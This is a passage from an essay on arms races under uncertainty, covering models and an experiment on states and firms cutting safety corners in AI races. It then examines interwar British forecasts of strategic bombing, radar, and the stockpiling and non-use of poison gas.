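Uncertainty still adds a little risk in this example. The two states face a 12% chance of disaster when they have to guess whether the prize is real. If they could find out before the race, they would have no reason to cut corners four times in five. In the fifth case they would race at full enmity, with a 49% chance of disaster. The average risk would be slightly lower, at 10%, but all of it would come from the cases where the weapon turns out to work.

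The illustration also assumes that a technology with no military value can still cause a disaster. This is reasonable for a pathogen, which could escape from a laboratory even if it had no military use, but less reasonable for a technology that is dangerous only because it is powerful. If a technology without military value is also harmless, the states' choices affect them only when the technology does have value, so they should choose as if that were certain. A lead of 0.09 would again give a safety level of 0.1. Uncertainty would not make the states more careful, though disasters would be rarer because most of the technologies would be harmless.

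A more serious objection is that some governments may regard a rival's victory as worse than a shared disaster. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, where the two are equally bad, and set aside higher values. If a government thinks losing would be five times as bad as a disaster, its enmity, η, is 5, and multiplying that by a q of 0.2 gives 1. It would then be as reckless as a government that was certain of the prize and considered defeat and disaster equally bad. Multiplying a small probability by a huge loss in this way can also justify building almost any weapon.

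Competitors may also race for a prize that they correctly expect to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because each fears that the others will go ahead regardless.

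States' behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard real-options theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race to pre-empt the other side. But two governments would behave the same way if they had overestimated what AI would do for them, or if they had estimated it correctly and dreaded losing.

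### Laggards and pauses

A state that doubts its own technology may be able to wait and learn more before using it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rivals that have this choice, a leader and a laggard. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it uses the technology at once despite the risk, and catching up reduces the danger to both.

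A numerical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the harm from a disaster is 1, the harm from losing the race is η, and a laggard that waits is sure to lose. If it uses the technology now, it has some chance of winning and some chance of causing a disaster. It is better off gambling when the chance of winning times η exceeds the chance of disaster times (1 − η). With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, the laggard gambles at η = 0.9, because 0.27 exceeds 0.02, but waits at η = 0.3, because 0.09 is less than 0.14. If its chance of winning is only 2%, it waits even at η = 0.9, because 0.018 is less than 0.02.

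This seems to contradict the earlier result that close races between enemies are the most dangerous. But here a state can hope to win later with a safer version. Two equal rivals both have that hope, while a laggard may feel that it is losing its chance. Helping a desperate laggard catch up could make the race safer if the technology is improving quickly and neither side has to act immediately, but more dangerous if both must act now.

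The same paper finds that making a technology safer can lead rivals to use the riskiest versions, which they had been avoiding, and that this offsets some or all of the benefit. Partial progress in testing a weapon could therefore lead to earlier deployment. That would not be reckless if the weapon had become safe enough, but a government could easily overestimate its safety.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether states would stop altogether. In its model, two states can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows the catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Its measure of uncertainty, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness,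 m, in the formula for winning, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10 and σ = 0.2 to m = 5.

More uncertainty (a higher σ) makes a pause easier to sustain. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time at σ = 0.1, but only 68% at σ = 0.2. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual pause is stable at σ = 0.1 only if each state thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. At σ = 0.2, that ratio falls to about 0.8. The ratio at which a state would pause even while its rival raced falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

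Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their model it affects only which state wins, and one always does. Even as σ grows without limit, each state keeps a 50% chance of winning. The result therefore supports the claim that states are more cautious when luck plays a larger part in who wins, but it does not test the effect of doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Readers can check the formulas, but the conclusion depends heavily on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be.

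### An experiment with people

All these results assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced the company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and usually had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received a prize worth £2.

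The risk from unsafe choices grew with the share of rounds in which a player made them. A player who always chose the unsafe option and won had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

The experiment supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general willingness to gamble did not predict unsafe choices. From the second round onwards, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time on average, compared with 64% in a group the researchers added later, whose maximum risk was 10%.

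The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen the unsafe option, the odds that a player would choose it too roughly doubled. This result came from an exploratory analysis but held across several versions of it.

The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is much weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In another version, the p-value was 0.113. Both estimates apply only when the two players had chosen safely in the previous round. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another.

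The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of uncertainty, because players knew the size of the prize and could see each other's moves and progress. Also, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas the disasters in most of the models hurt both sides. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness even when the penalty is large. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose simultaneously, so they cannot copy each other.

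### What the models leave out

Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what each state knows, whereas real governments exaggerate their progress, spy on each other and decide what to reveal. The model also assumes that both sides agree on how decisive the race is. A government that privately thinks a small lead is worth little may still cut corners if it believes its rival values a small lead highly, because it expects the rival to cut corners.

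The model also fixes each state's budget and doesn't let either state decline to enter the race, so it cannot show whether uncertainty leads to overinvestment. An uncertain state might take every precaution and still spend far too much, or it might stay out altogether, as most countries have done with nuclear weapons.

Treating a state as a single actor hides domestic causes of haste, such as the V-22 Osprey's funding deadline. Roussel and colleagues mention the American electoral cycle, which rewards leaders for results within four years.

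The most important assumption in these models is that safety only reduces performance. Some precautions do just slow a programme down, but trials that look for dangerous faults can also reveal whether a weapon works and what it would be good for. That information is worth little to a state already sure of the weapon's value, but it could save an uncertain state from buying a useless arsenal. None of these models includes this reason for an uncertain state to test thoroughly. The reason is weaker when the people running the tests would lose their programme if the results were bad.

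## Why did governments between the wars expect bombers to decide the next war?

A few small air raids in the First World War caused far more alarm than damage, and between the wars many airmen and officials assumed that bigger air forces would multiply the effect. They expected unstoppable bombing to end the next war in weeks, but they had no way to test whether frightened civilians would force a government to surrender. British officials made numerical estimates based on this belief, so we can check which estimates were wrong and whether anyone could have known at the time.

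### A theory of quick victory

The Italian officer Douhet made the fullest case for the bomber in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that the First World War had lasted so long because modern firearms favoured the defender, and that aircraft would reverse this by flying over the trenches to attack cities. Civilians would panic and demand peace, perhaps before their army and navy had mobilised. He thought such wars might be more humane than earlier ones because they would end sooner and might shed less blood.

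Douhet argued that defending against bombers took far more aircraft than attacking with them. If an enemy can reach twenty targets and send its whole force against any of them, a defender who cannot tell which is next needs a force as large as the enemy's at each one, or twenty times as many aircraft. Bombing the enemy's airfields and cities first would take fewer aircraft. The argument assumes that the defender gets no useful warning, which was realistic in 1921, because fighters in the First World War had seldom taken off in time to stop a raid.

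His estimate of what bombs could do was equally simple. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle ten times as wide has a hundred times the area, so destroying it would take ten tons of these materials, plus another ten tons of metal casing. Ten aircraft could carry that. A force of 1,000 bombers, with half of them flying each day, could therefore destroy fifty such circles a day. The whole force would cost about as much as one battleship. He made no allowance for bombs that miss, overlap or fail to explode.

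Douhet's evidence was thin. Austro-Hungarian aircraft attacked the Italian town of Treviso 32 times between 1916 and 1918 and dropped about 75 tons of bombs. He calculated that the same weight dropped in a single day would have wiped out the town and most of its people. In fact, the first raids killed 30 civilians and wounded 50, and the population then left. His evidence of panic was a funeral for air-raid victims in Brescia, where a mourner mistook a bird for an enemy aircraft and terrified the crowd. People in Brescia were clearly afraid, but that does not show they would have made Italy surrender.

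Douhet admitted that nobody could yet estimate exactly how aircraft and poison gas would affect future wars. He also warned that Germany could develop such weapons secretly, and that a country which waited for another's example would lose. Yet he argued more from conviction than from a wish to hedge against uncertainty. He had "no hesitation" in asserting that the new weapons would overturn every known form of war, and he called his main conclusion an axiom.

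British airmen drew these ideas mostly from their own experience, not from Douhet. Time magazine reported in the 1930s that thousands of young air officers around the world used his book as their standard text, but a review titled *The Command of the Air* (1944) noted that few of his critics had read him in Italian and that an English translation had only just appeared in Britain.

Hugh Trenchard commanded the British bombers that attacked Germany in 1918 and later led the Royal Air Force (RAF). In the *Tenth Supplement to The London Gazette*, Trenchard (1919) wrote that the moral effect of bombing outweighed the material effect by "20 to 1". He mentioned captured letters but gave no measurement to support the ratio. He had spread his attacks over many towns partly because he had too few aircraft to destroy any one of them, so the only large effect he could hope for was on morale.

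Trenchard also recorded good evidence of the bomber's weaknesses. A squadron that set out for Mainz on 31 July 1918 met forty German fighters and lost seven of its nine aircraft. One night in June, only one of the bombers sent to Mannheim reached it, and that one missed its airfield on the way home and landed 160 miles away. In five months his force dropped 550 tons of bombs, two-fifths of them on German airfields, and lost 109 aircraft, about one for every five tons dropped.

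The RAF had a strong reason to stress the promise of bombers over their problems. Thin (2008), in *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*, describes how the RAF fought off army and navy threats to its independence between 1919 and 1923 by emphasising what bombers could do on their own. An air force that only helped soldiers and sailors would have had a weaker claim to be a separate service. RAF leaders may well have believed what they said, as advocates of new weapons often do.

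American airmen had similar ambitions. Billy Mitchell, a general best known for sinking a captured German battleship in trials in 1921, argued that aircraft could bypass armies and strike a country's "vital centers" directly. In the 1930s the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, developed this into the theory of the industrial web. Its instructors taught that a modern economy depends on a small number of power stations, railway junctions and specialised factories, so destroying those would bring the rest to a halt. Under Trenchard's theory, bombs could land anywhere in a town, but the American plan required accurate bombing, which the school expected bombers to achieve in daylight.

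British planners made a comparable calculation before the war. They estimated that they could paralyse Germany's war industry by attacking 19 coking plants and 26 power stations in the Ruhr. They expected this to take 3,000 flights, or about 67 per target, and to lose 176 aircraft. The RAF could have tested over England whether crews could find a power station.

### Fifty casualties per ton

In May 1917, Germany began a twelve-month campaign of aeroplane raids on Britain to break the public's will to fight. The worst raid came on 13 June, when twenty bombers killed 162 people in London. According to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a British government history, aeroplanes and airships together killed 1,413 people in Britain during the war.

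British officials based their forecasts for the next war on German air raids in the First World War. The RAF's Air Staff started from sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18, which killed 270 people and injured 818, according to *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services (Titmuss, 1950). The Air Staff believed the Germans had dropped 21 tons of bombs, which gives 52 casualties per ton. In 1924 it rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

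In *The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter, Titmuss disputes this figure. The Germans had probably dropped about 24.5 tons, more than the figure assumed. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter caused another 28. Excluding those casualties and using the higher tonnage lowers the rate to 38 per ton. The sample was also tiny, since two raids caused over 40 per cent of the casualties. And the rate could not have stayed constant in a long attack, because people would have left the city.

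The Air Staff could have used a much lower figure, the 16 casualties per ton that German bombing had caused across the whole country. It reasonably preferred the London rate because it expected the next enemy to aim at London, but this choice tripled every later estimate.

The other half of the calculation was how much an enemy could drop, and this estimate kept growing. In 1922 Lord Balfour, chairing the Committee of Imperial Defence, warned that a continental enemy could drop 75 tons of bombs a day on London. By 1934 the Air Staff expected Germany to be able to drop 150 tons a day by 1942. In 1937 it estimated that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. After assuming that a third of this would be used against France and allowing for weather, defences and accidents, it expected 644 tons a day to fall on Britain.

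The Committee of Imperial Defence assumed in 1937 that the attack would last sixty days. At 600 tons a day, a little under the Air Staff's figure, the sum is

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties

of whom a third would die. These are the committee's totals of 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured.

Later casualty assumptions were higher still. According to reports from the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938. The Home Office raised its assumed rate to 72 casualties per ton, 24 of them deaths. Airminded's *Repost*, an article on a historian's website about air power, combines this rate with 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day and 700 on each day after. Over sixty days, those figures imply almost 1.1 million deaths.

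Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome in a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | Pre-war estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Casualties per ton in large cities** | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| **Deaths per ton in large cities** | 17 to 24 | 4 to 5 |
| **Bombs dropped on London by aircraft** | Almost 10,000 tons in two weeks | Under 10,000 tons in the whole war |
| **Civilians killed in Britain** | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |

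Titmuss blames the assumed casualty rate more than the assumed tonnage, which is right for the country as a whole. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on Britain during the war, nearly twice the 36,000 in the calculation above. At 17 deaths per ton, that would have killed 1.2 million people, twenty times the real number. Many bombs fell outside large cities, which explains part of the gap, but even in the cities the assumed death rate was about four times too high.

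The forecast was just as wrong about the pace of bombing, and that error may have mattered more. Germany did not begin its mass attack on London until September 1940, a year into the war, and then spread it over many months. That gave people time to leave and to build shelters, much as the raids on Treviso had given residents time to leave. The forecast proved wrong partly because the government had acted on it.

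### What officials could have known

Titmuss is sympathetic to the planners, who had a duty to consider the worst and could not know it would not happen. It is hard to fault them for preparing hospitals and evacuation. But the government had refused to pay for research into high-explosive bombs, so for years it knew little about their effects on buildings and people. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute it with the Air Staff.

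By the middle of 1939 the Home Office had better evidence. Figures for nearly all the bombing of Barcelona showed 17 casualties per ton of bombs, close to the rate British cities would later suffer. Titmuss could not establish whether the other ministries saw these figures. By then it was too late to change much, but the government could have improved its earlier estimate by starting research on bombs ten years before, at little cost compared with an air force.

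The belief that morale would collapse was based on even less evidence. In 1924 a committee on air raid precautions concluded that the moral effect of bombing would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. It had received reports that as many as 300,000 Londoners sheltered in underground stations on one night in 1918, which could have been panic or a sensible way to avoid bombs. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three to four million cases within six months. Officials planned to use troops to keep order at railway stations. Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found almost no evidence that the fear was based on more than instinct.

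Although planners exaggerated some dangers, they badly underestimated homelessness. For every civilian killed, bombs drove about thirty-five from their homes, which took the authorities by surprise in 1940. They had been so obsessed with mass death, issuing a million burial forms in April 1939, that they had given much less thought to the likelier problem of housing survivors.

### Counting aircraft

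In November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", which became a slogan for the fear of bombing. He argued in the speech, which Airminded reproduces in full, that a city's defenders would have to search many cubic miles of sky, perhaps full of cloud, for aircraft flying at 20,000 feet. He concluded that the only defence was to kill more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did. He also thought that fear of such attacks would make governments arm further.

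Baldwin was speaking about disarmament, but people drew opposite conclusions from his phrase. In a later debate described in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), neither side questioned it, but they still disagreed about how much to spend. Baldwin took it as proof that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour took it as proof that more aircraft would not help.

The British government settled on parity, an air force as large as any within striking distance. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that Germany had already caught up with Britain in the air. He was exaggerating, but the government could not be sure of that. Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935) records that in May the Commons considered Hitler's new statement that he would limit the German air force. Baldwin admitted in that debate that he had misjudged how fast it would grow. The government then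 adopted a plan for about 1,500 front-line aircraft at home by 1937, one of a series of expansion schemes that ran until the war.

Britain sought parity with Germany in the air partly out of fear and partly because nobody knew how many bombers it needed to deter or defeat Germany, while anyone could compare two totals. Those totals did not reflect differences in range, bomb load, reserves and training. Britain built more than 2,000 Fairey Battles, light bombers that added to its numbers but were slow and poorly armed. German fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroyed many of them over France in May 1940. The Battle is probably the clearest British case of overinvestment, since the Air Staff had doubts about the aircraft well before the war.

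Uncertainty about rivals made the problem worse. The historian Wesley Wark found in *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985) that British intelligence at first underestimated German rearmament, then exaggerated it in the years before Munich. The Air Staff also misjudged what German bombers were for, a mistake that an accurate count of them would not have corrected. It assumed that Germany was building them for a knock-out blow against London, when German airmen were preparing largely to support their army.

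The fear reached its height in September 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told his cabinet that he had flown up the Thames and imagined a German bomber on the same course. That month a German air force study concluded that the air force did not have the means to defeat Britain from the air. Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war, including an unready army and a reluctant public, so we cannot say that fear of bombing decided the matter. But if it contributed, the bomber had real military value, because it helped Germany get its way in a crisis even though Germany lacked the capability that Britain feared.

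### Why nobody banned the bomber

Governments tried to escape the race at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. Delegates discussed limits on the size of aircraft, a ban on bombing civilians and a ban on all bombers. Baldwin thought most of these proposals were futile. If aircraft had to be smaller, he said, scientists would invent a powerful bomb "about the size of a walnut". He also doubted that a country facing defeat would keep a promise not to bomb.

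Baldwin favoured abolishing all air forces if it were possible, but a government could turn airliners into bombers. Abolishing military aircraft would therefore give the advantage to whichever country had the most civil ones. Germany had a large airline industry, although the peace treaty barred it from having an air force. France proposed international control of civil aviation, but Baldwin complained that nobody knew quite what this meant.

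The casualty estimate made this problem harder to solve. At 50 casualties per ton, a hundred airliners carrying a ton of bombs each would cause 5,000 casualties per trip, so even a small breach of the treaty would look intolerable. At the true rate they would cause fewer than 2,000, and crews with no training in bombing would probably have caused even fewer. Governments that overestimate a weapon need stricter inspection before they will give it up, and strict inspection is the hardest thing to agree on.

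Other obstacles had nothing to do with the bomber's value. Britain asked for an exception so that it could go on bombing rebels in parts of its empire. In March 1933, in a debate reported as *Discussion in the House of Commons*, Winston Churchill argued that France could not be expected to cut its air force while Germany remained as it was. He also complained that Baldwin had caused alarm without offering a solution. The Spectator (1932) had made a similar criticism within days of Baldwin's speech. Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, and the talks petered out the following year.

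A better understanding of bombing probably would not have saved the talks, because Hitler wanted to rearm regardless of the bomber's military value. It might, however, have made airliners less of an obstacle.

### What the bombers did

The Blitz, Germany's main bombing campaign against British cities, lasted from September 1940 to May 1941. Most German bombers got through at night, as Baldwin had predicted, and the campaign killed some 40,000 people. But the people they bombed carried on, without the collapse that officials had feared.

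British bombers had trouble even reaching their targets. In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compare 633 photographs taken during night raids with the crews' reports. Fandom's *Butt Report* gives his results, which first circulated on 18 August. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the smoky Ruhr valley, the figure was one in ten. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about a thousand times the area that Douhet expected ten aircraft to destroy.

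If uncertainty had been driving the investment, we would expect results this bad to have reduced it, but the RAF changed its target instead. An order of February 1942 told its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Cities were also easier for crews to find than factories. Most historians treat this as a last resort after precise bombing had failed. Thin disagrees, arguing that the RAF had believed in attacking whole towns since 1917 but could not say so openly in peacetime. He acknowledges that his archival research was brief. On either account, Britain did not respond to the disappointing evidence by buying fewer bombers, partly because it had few other ways to attack Germany in 1942.

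Bombing accuracy improved slowly. In April 1942, 69 aircraft raided Cologne using a new radio navigation system, but some bombs fell ten miles away, according to Canada's official history. Another chapter reports that in a later attack on Berlin, only five of 468 plotted photographs were within three miles of the aiming point. Because Berlin was so large, the raid still destroyed thirteen industrial works and more than 2,000 houses.

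The bombers also suffered heavy losses getting through. The RAF lost 4.1 per cent of its bombers per raid in 1942. A crew normally had to fly thirty raids, and at that rate only 28 per cent of crews would survive them all. More than 57,000 people died serving in Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force.

Historians still argue over whether the campaign was worth it. The Strategic Bombing Survey, a large American team that examined the results on the ground after the war, judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe. But it also found that German arms production had kept rising until the middle of 1944 and that demoralised workers had mostly gone on working. Attacks on oil and transport in the last year did the most damage, which gives some support to the industrial web theory. By then the Allies had long-range fighters to escort their bombers, though the Tactical School had not thought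 escorts necessary.

Richard Overy concludes in *The Bombing War* (2013) that bombing largely failed to do what its advocates had promised. His earlier *Why the Allies Won* (1995) stressed its indirect effects, such as forcing Germany to keep at home guns and fighters that its armies needed. Adam Tooze credits it with more in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), arguing that the attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 halted the growth of German arms production. Economic historians also tend to judge bombing as one part of a long struggle, unlike the war of a few days that Douhet expected. *War of attrition*, for example, treats it alongside the naval blockade as a way of wearing down Germany's economy while its armed forces were losing men and equipment at the front.

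The share of Britain's war effort that went to the bomber offensive is as uncertain as the offensive's benefit. Thin cites estimates from 7 to 33 per cent. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* puts the share of British war production that went to the air forces at 40 to 50 per cent, but this includes fighters and every other kind of aircraft. The diversion of German guns and fighters might alone justify an offensive that took 7 per cent of the war effort, but one that took 33 per cent would need to have achieved much more.

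Neither side's case shows that the pre-war theory was right. Richard Hallion, a US Air Force historian, wrote in a foreword to Douhet (1921) that later wars had proved Douhet's central idea, the importance of controlling the air. Many of Douhet's critics would accept that. But Douhet also claimed that bombing would quickly break a people's will, and he expected defenders to be helpless. Tami Davis Biddle argues in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (2002) that British and American airmen held on to such beliefs by reading the experience of 1914–18 selectively. Trenchard's dispatch, in which he stated his ratio confidently and listed many lost aircraft, fits her account well.

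### Radar and fighters

Britain also made a very good investment in radar under the same uncertainty. In early 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt proposed detecting aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. Hugh Dowding, who ran RAF research, wanted a demonstration before he would pay for it. On 26 February Watson-Watt's assistant used a BBC transmitter near Daventry to detect a bomber about eight miles away. The government then released roughly £12,000 for the first year's work and paid for a chain of coastal radar stations only as the results improved.

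This is close to the best course under real-options theory, since a failed test would have cost the government very little. The main doubt about radar was technical, and an experiment could resolve it in a morning, but no such experiment could settle the doubts about civilian morale.

Radar also undermined Douhet's arithmetic, which assumed that defenders needed a separate force at each of twenty targets. If they could see a raid coming, they could send one force to wherever the bombers were going. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, argued that the RAF should put preventing a German knock-out blow ahead of delivering its own. He also noted that fighters were cheaper than bombers. The Air Staff objected, but the cabinet agreed with Inskip and gave fighters a higher priority. In the summer of 1940 those fighters, guided by radar, shot down so many German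 bombers by day that Germany switched mainly to night raids.

The decision was partly luck. When Baldwin spoke in 1932, no one had shown him a way to find a bomber in cloud, and his claim was a fair summary of what experts believed. Britain also kept developing the heavy bombers it had ordered in 1936 alongside its fighters, and through the winter of 1940–41 those fighters could do little against German aircraft in the dark.

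## Why did states stockpile poison gas and then hardly use it?

Governments stockpiled poison gas in case an enemy used it first. The main powers held back from using it in the Second World War, chiefly because each expected the others to retaliate and few generals thought gas would gain them much. They had better evidence about gas than about bombers because armies had already fought with it for three and a half years. By 1918 those armies knew that gas injured many soldiers, killed fairly few and rarely won ground from troops with good masks.

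### The gas race of 1915–18

The first gases used in the First World War were irritants, which had little effect. The Western Front Association's *Professor Fritz Haber* recounts that Germany fired an irritant at Neuve Chapelle in October 1914 and tear gas on the Russian front in January 1915. France had tear gas grenades and Britain experimented with stink bombs. The Hague Declaration of 1899 had forbidden such weapons in principle. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) reports that after these failures, the German chemist Fritz Haber proposed the simpler method of releasing readily available chlorine from cylinders and letting a breeze carry it over the enemy's trenches.

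German troops released chlorine gas near Ypres, in Belgium, at six in the evening on 22 April 1915. More than 160 tonnes drifted towards the Allied line, and the Algerian troops in its path choked or ran, according to Legion Magazine's *Mad scientist*. The attack opened a gap about four miles wide. The Germans advanced roughly two miles and dug in. They failed to break through because they lacked reserves, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war.

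Haber's adjutant claimed forty years later that the army could have made a decisive advance if it had not doubted the new weapon. He was not impartial, and Germany also needed troops for an offensive in the east. But if he was right, doubts about gas led Germany to commit few troops to its first large gas attack. Such caution is usually sensible with an unproven weapon, but it worked badly here because much of the value of gas lay in surprise, which the first attack used up.

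Within days of the German gas attack at Ypres, Allied soldiers were tying wet cloths over their faces, and by July the British army had given all its troops in France hoods of chemically treated flannel. In September, five months after Ypres, Britain released its own chlorine at Loos. In places the wind blew it back, injuring more than 2,000 British soldiers, seven of whom died. But the wind on that front usually blows from the west, so over a longer contest the Allies were better placed than Germany to use gas.

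The next German gas, phosgene, was more poisonous than chlorine and harder to notice, and its victims could collapse hours after breathing it. Germany first released it against the British in December 1915. The British had expected it and were already issuing hoods treated to stop it. The attack killed about 120 men. Both sides moved from cylinders to shells, which depended less on the wind.

Mustard gas gave Germany its longest lead in gas warfare. From July 1917 German guns fired it at troops whose masks protected their lungs and eyes but not their skin. It soaked through clothing, raised blisters and could contaminate ground for days. The French first fired their own mustard gas after eleven months and the British after fourteen. Germany still could not turn the lead into victory. Because the gas lingered, it was more useful for denying ground to an enemy than for attacking across it.

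### Was gas a failure?

Gas killed or wounded an estimated 1,296,853 soldiers in the First World War, according to Legion Magazine. That figure is much less certain than it looks, because more than a third of it is estimated casualties for Russia, which kept poor records. The total includes about 91,000 deaths, three-fifths of them Russian. Around nine million soldiers died in the war and 21 million were wounded, so gas caused roughly 4 per cent of all casualties and 1 per cent of deaths.

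The economic historian L. F. Haber, Fritz Haber's son, judged in *The Poisonous Cloud* (1986) that gas had failed. He granted that it had some tactical successes, notably helping to break the Italian line at Caporetto in October 1917, but argued that it was unpredictable and that masks blunted its effects. Gas made fighting more complicated for everyone. In his view the tank, the aircraft and the light machine gun, unlike gas, had changed the war by 1918.

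Charles Foulkes, who commanded Britain's gas troops, had claimed far more for the weapon. Historians have criticised him for exaggerating its effects at Loos and relying too much on what prisoners told him. Albert Palazzo makes a better case in *Seeking Victory on the Western Front* (2000), arguing that gas helped the British advance in 1918 by keeping German gunners from their work. Death counts don't measure this effect, because a gunner in a mask tires quickly and sees badly even if he is unharmed, nor do they measure the burden on hospitals. Gas caused more than a quarter of American battle casualties, but only about 2 per cent of those men died, compared with about a quarter of those hit by other weapons.

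Both historians could be right. L. F. Haber asked whether gas changed the course of the war, and it seems not to have done so once both sides had gas and masks. Palazzo's evidence suggests that an army without gas would have been at a disadvantage against one that had it. A government that accepted both points would want a stockpile but have little reason to start a gas war.

### Claims and masks between the wars

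People who feared bombers usually expected them to carry gas, and a League of Nations expert report of 1924 added to the alarm. Some of the wildest claims concerned lewisite, an arsenic compound that American chemists developed in 1918, too late to use in battle. In *The Next War* (1921), the journalist Will Irwin reported an expert's opinion that a dozen large lewisite bombs and a favourable wind might have wiped out the population of Berlin. Later tests were disappointing, because lewisite breaks down quickly in damp air and causes immediate pain, which warns people to put on their masks.

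Gas also had defenders. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had breathed chlorine in wartime experiments on masks, argued in *Callinicus* (1925) that mustard gas was more humane than shells because only about one in forty of its British casualties had died. His argument was fair for soldiers with masks and field hospitals, but much less reassuring for city civilians without either.

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war but allowed states to keep making and storing them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it for fifty years. In practice the protocol was a promise not to use these weapons first, and a government that doubted its rivals' promises had good reason to keep gas of its own.

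By the outbreak of war in 1939, the British government had issued about 38 million gas masks to civilians, but no gas attack came. The masks were cheap compared with an air force and made an attack less worthwhile, so the absence of one does not show that Britain overinvested in them.

Italy used gas against Ethiopians, who had almost no masks and could not retaliate with gas. From December 1935, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and civilians, although both countries had accepted the Geneva Protocol. The gas caused great suffering, but historians disagree about how much it contributed to Italy's victory, because Italy also had far more aircraft, artillery and tanks. Japan later used gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas either.

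### Why the main powers held back

The main powers held enormous stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but never used it against each other on the battlefield. Germany made roughly 70,000 tons, Britain about 35,000 and the United States about 140,000. The American total alone was more than all armies had released in the First World War.

Deterrence explains most of the restraint. In February 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against any aggressor that used them first. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), his colleagues considered this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. But a secret stockpile cannot deter anyone, and President Roosevelt made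 a similar threat publicly in June 1943. The best evidence that such threats mattered is that Ethiopia and China had no stockpiles and their enemies used gas against them.

Keeping gas close enough for retaliation was dangerous in itself. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The Allies had brought the bombs in case Germany used gas first. More than 600 servicemen went to hospital with mustard gas injuries, and 83 of them died.

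Many officers also disliked gas for practical reasons. Germany's early victories depended on sudden attacks by tanks and bombers, with infantry close behind. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* points out that gas would have contaminated the ground those soldiers had to cross. The German army also relied heavily on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. Despite its large stockpile, Germany never had as much gas as its generals wanted. The same article finds little evidence for the popular theory that Hitler held back because of his experiences in the First World War.

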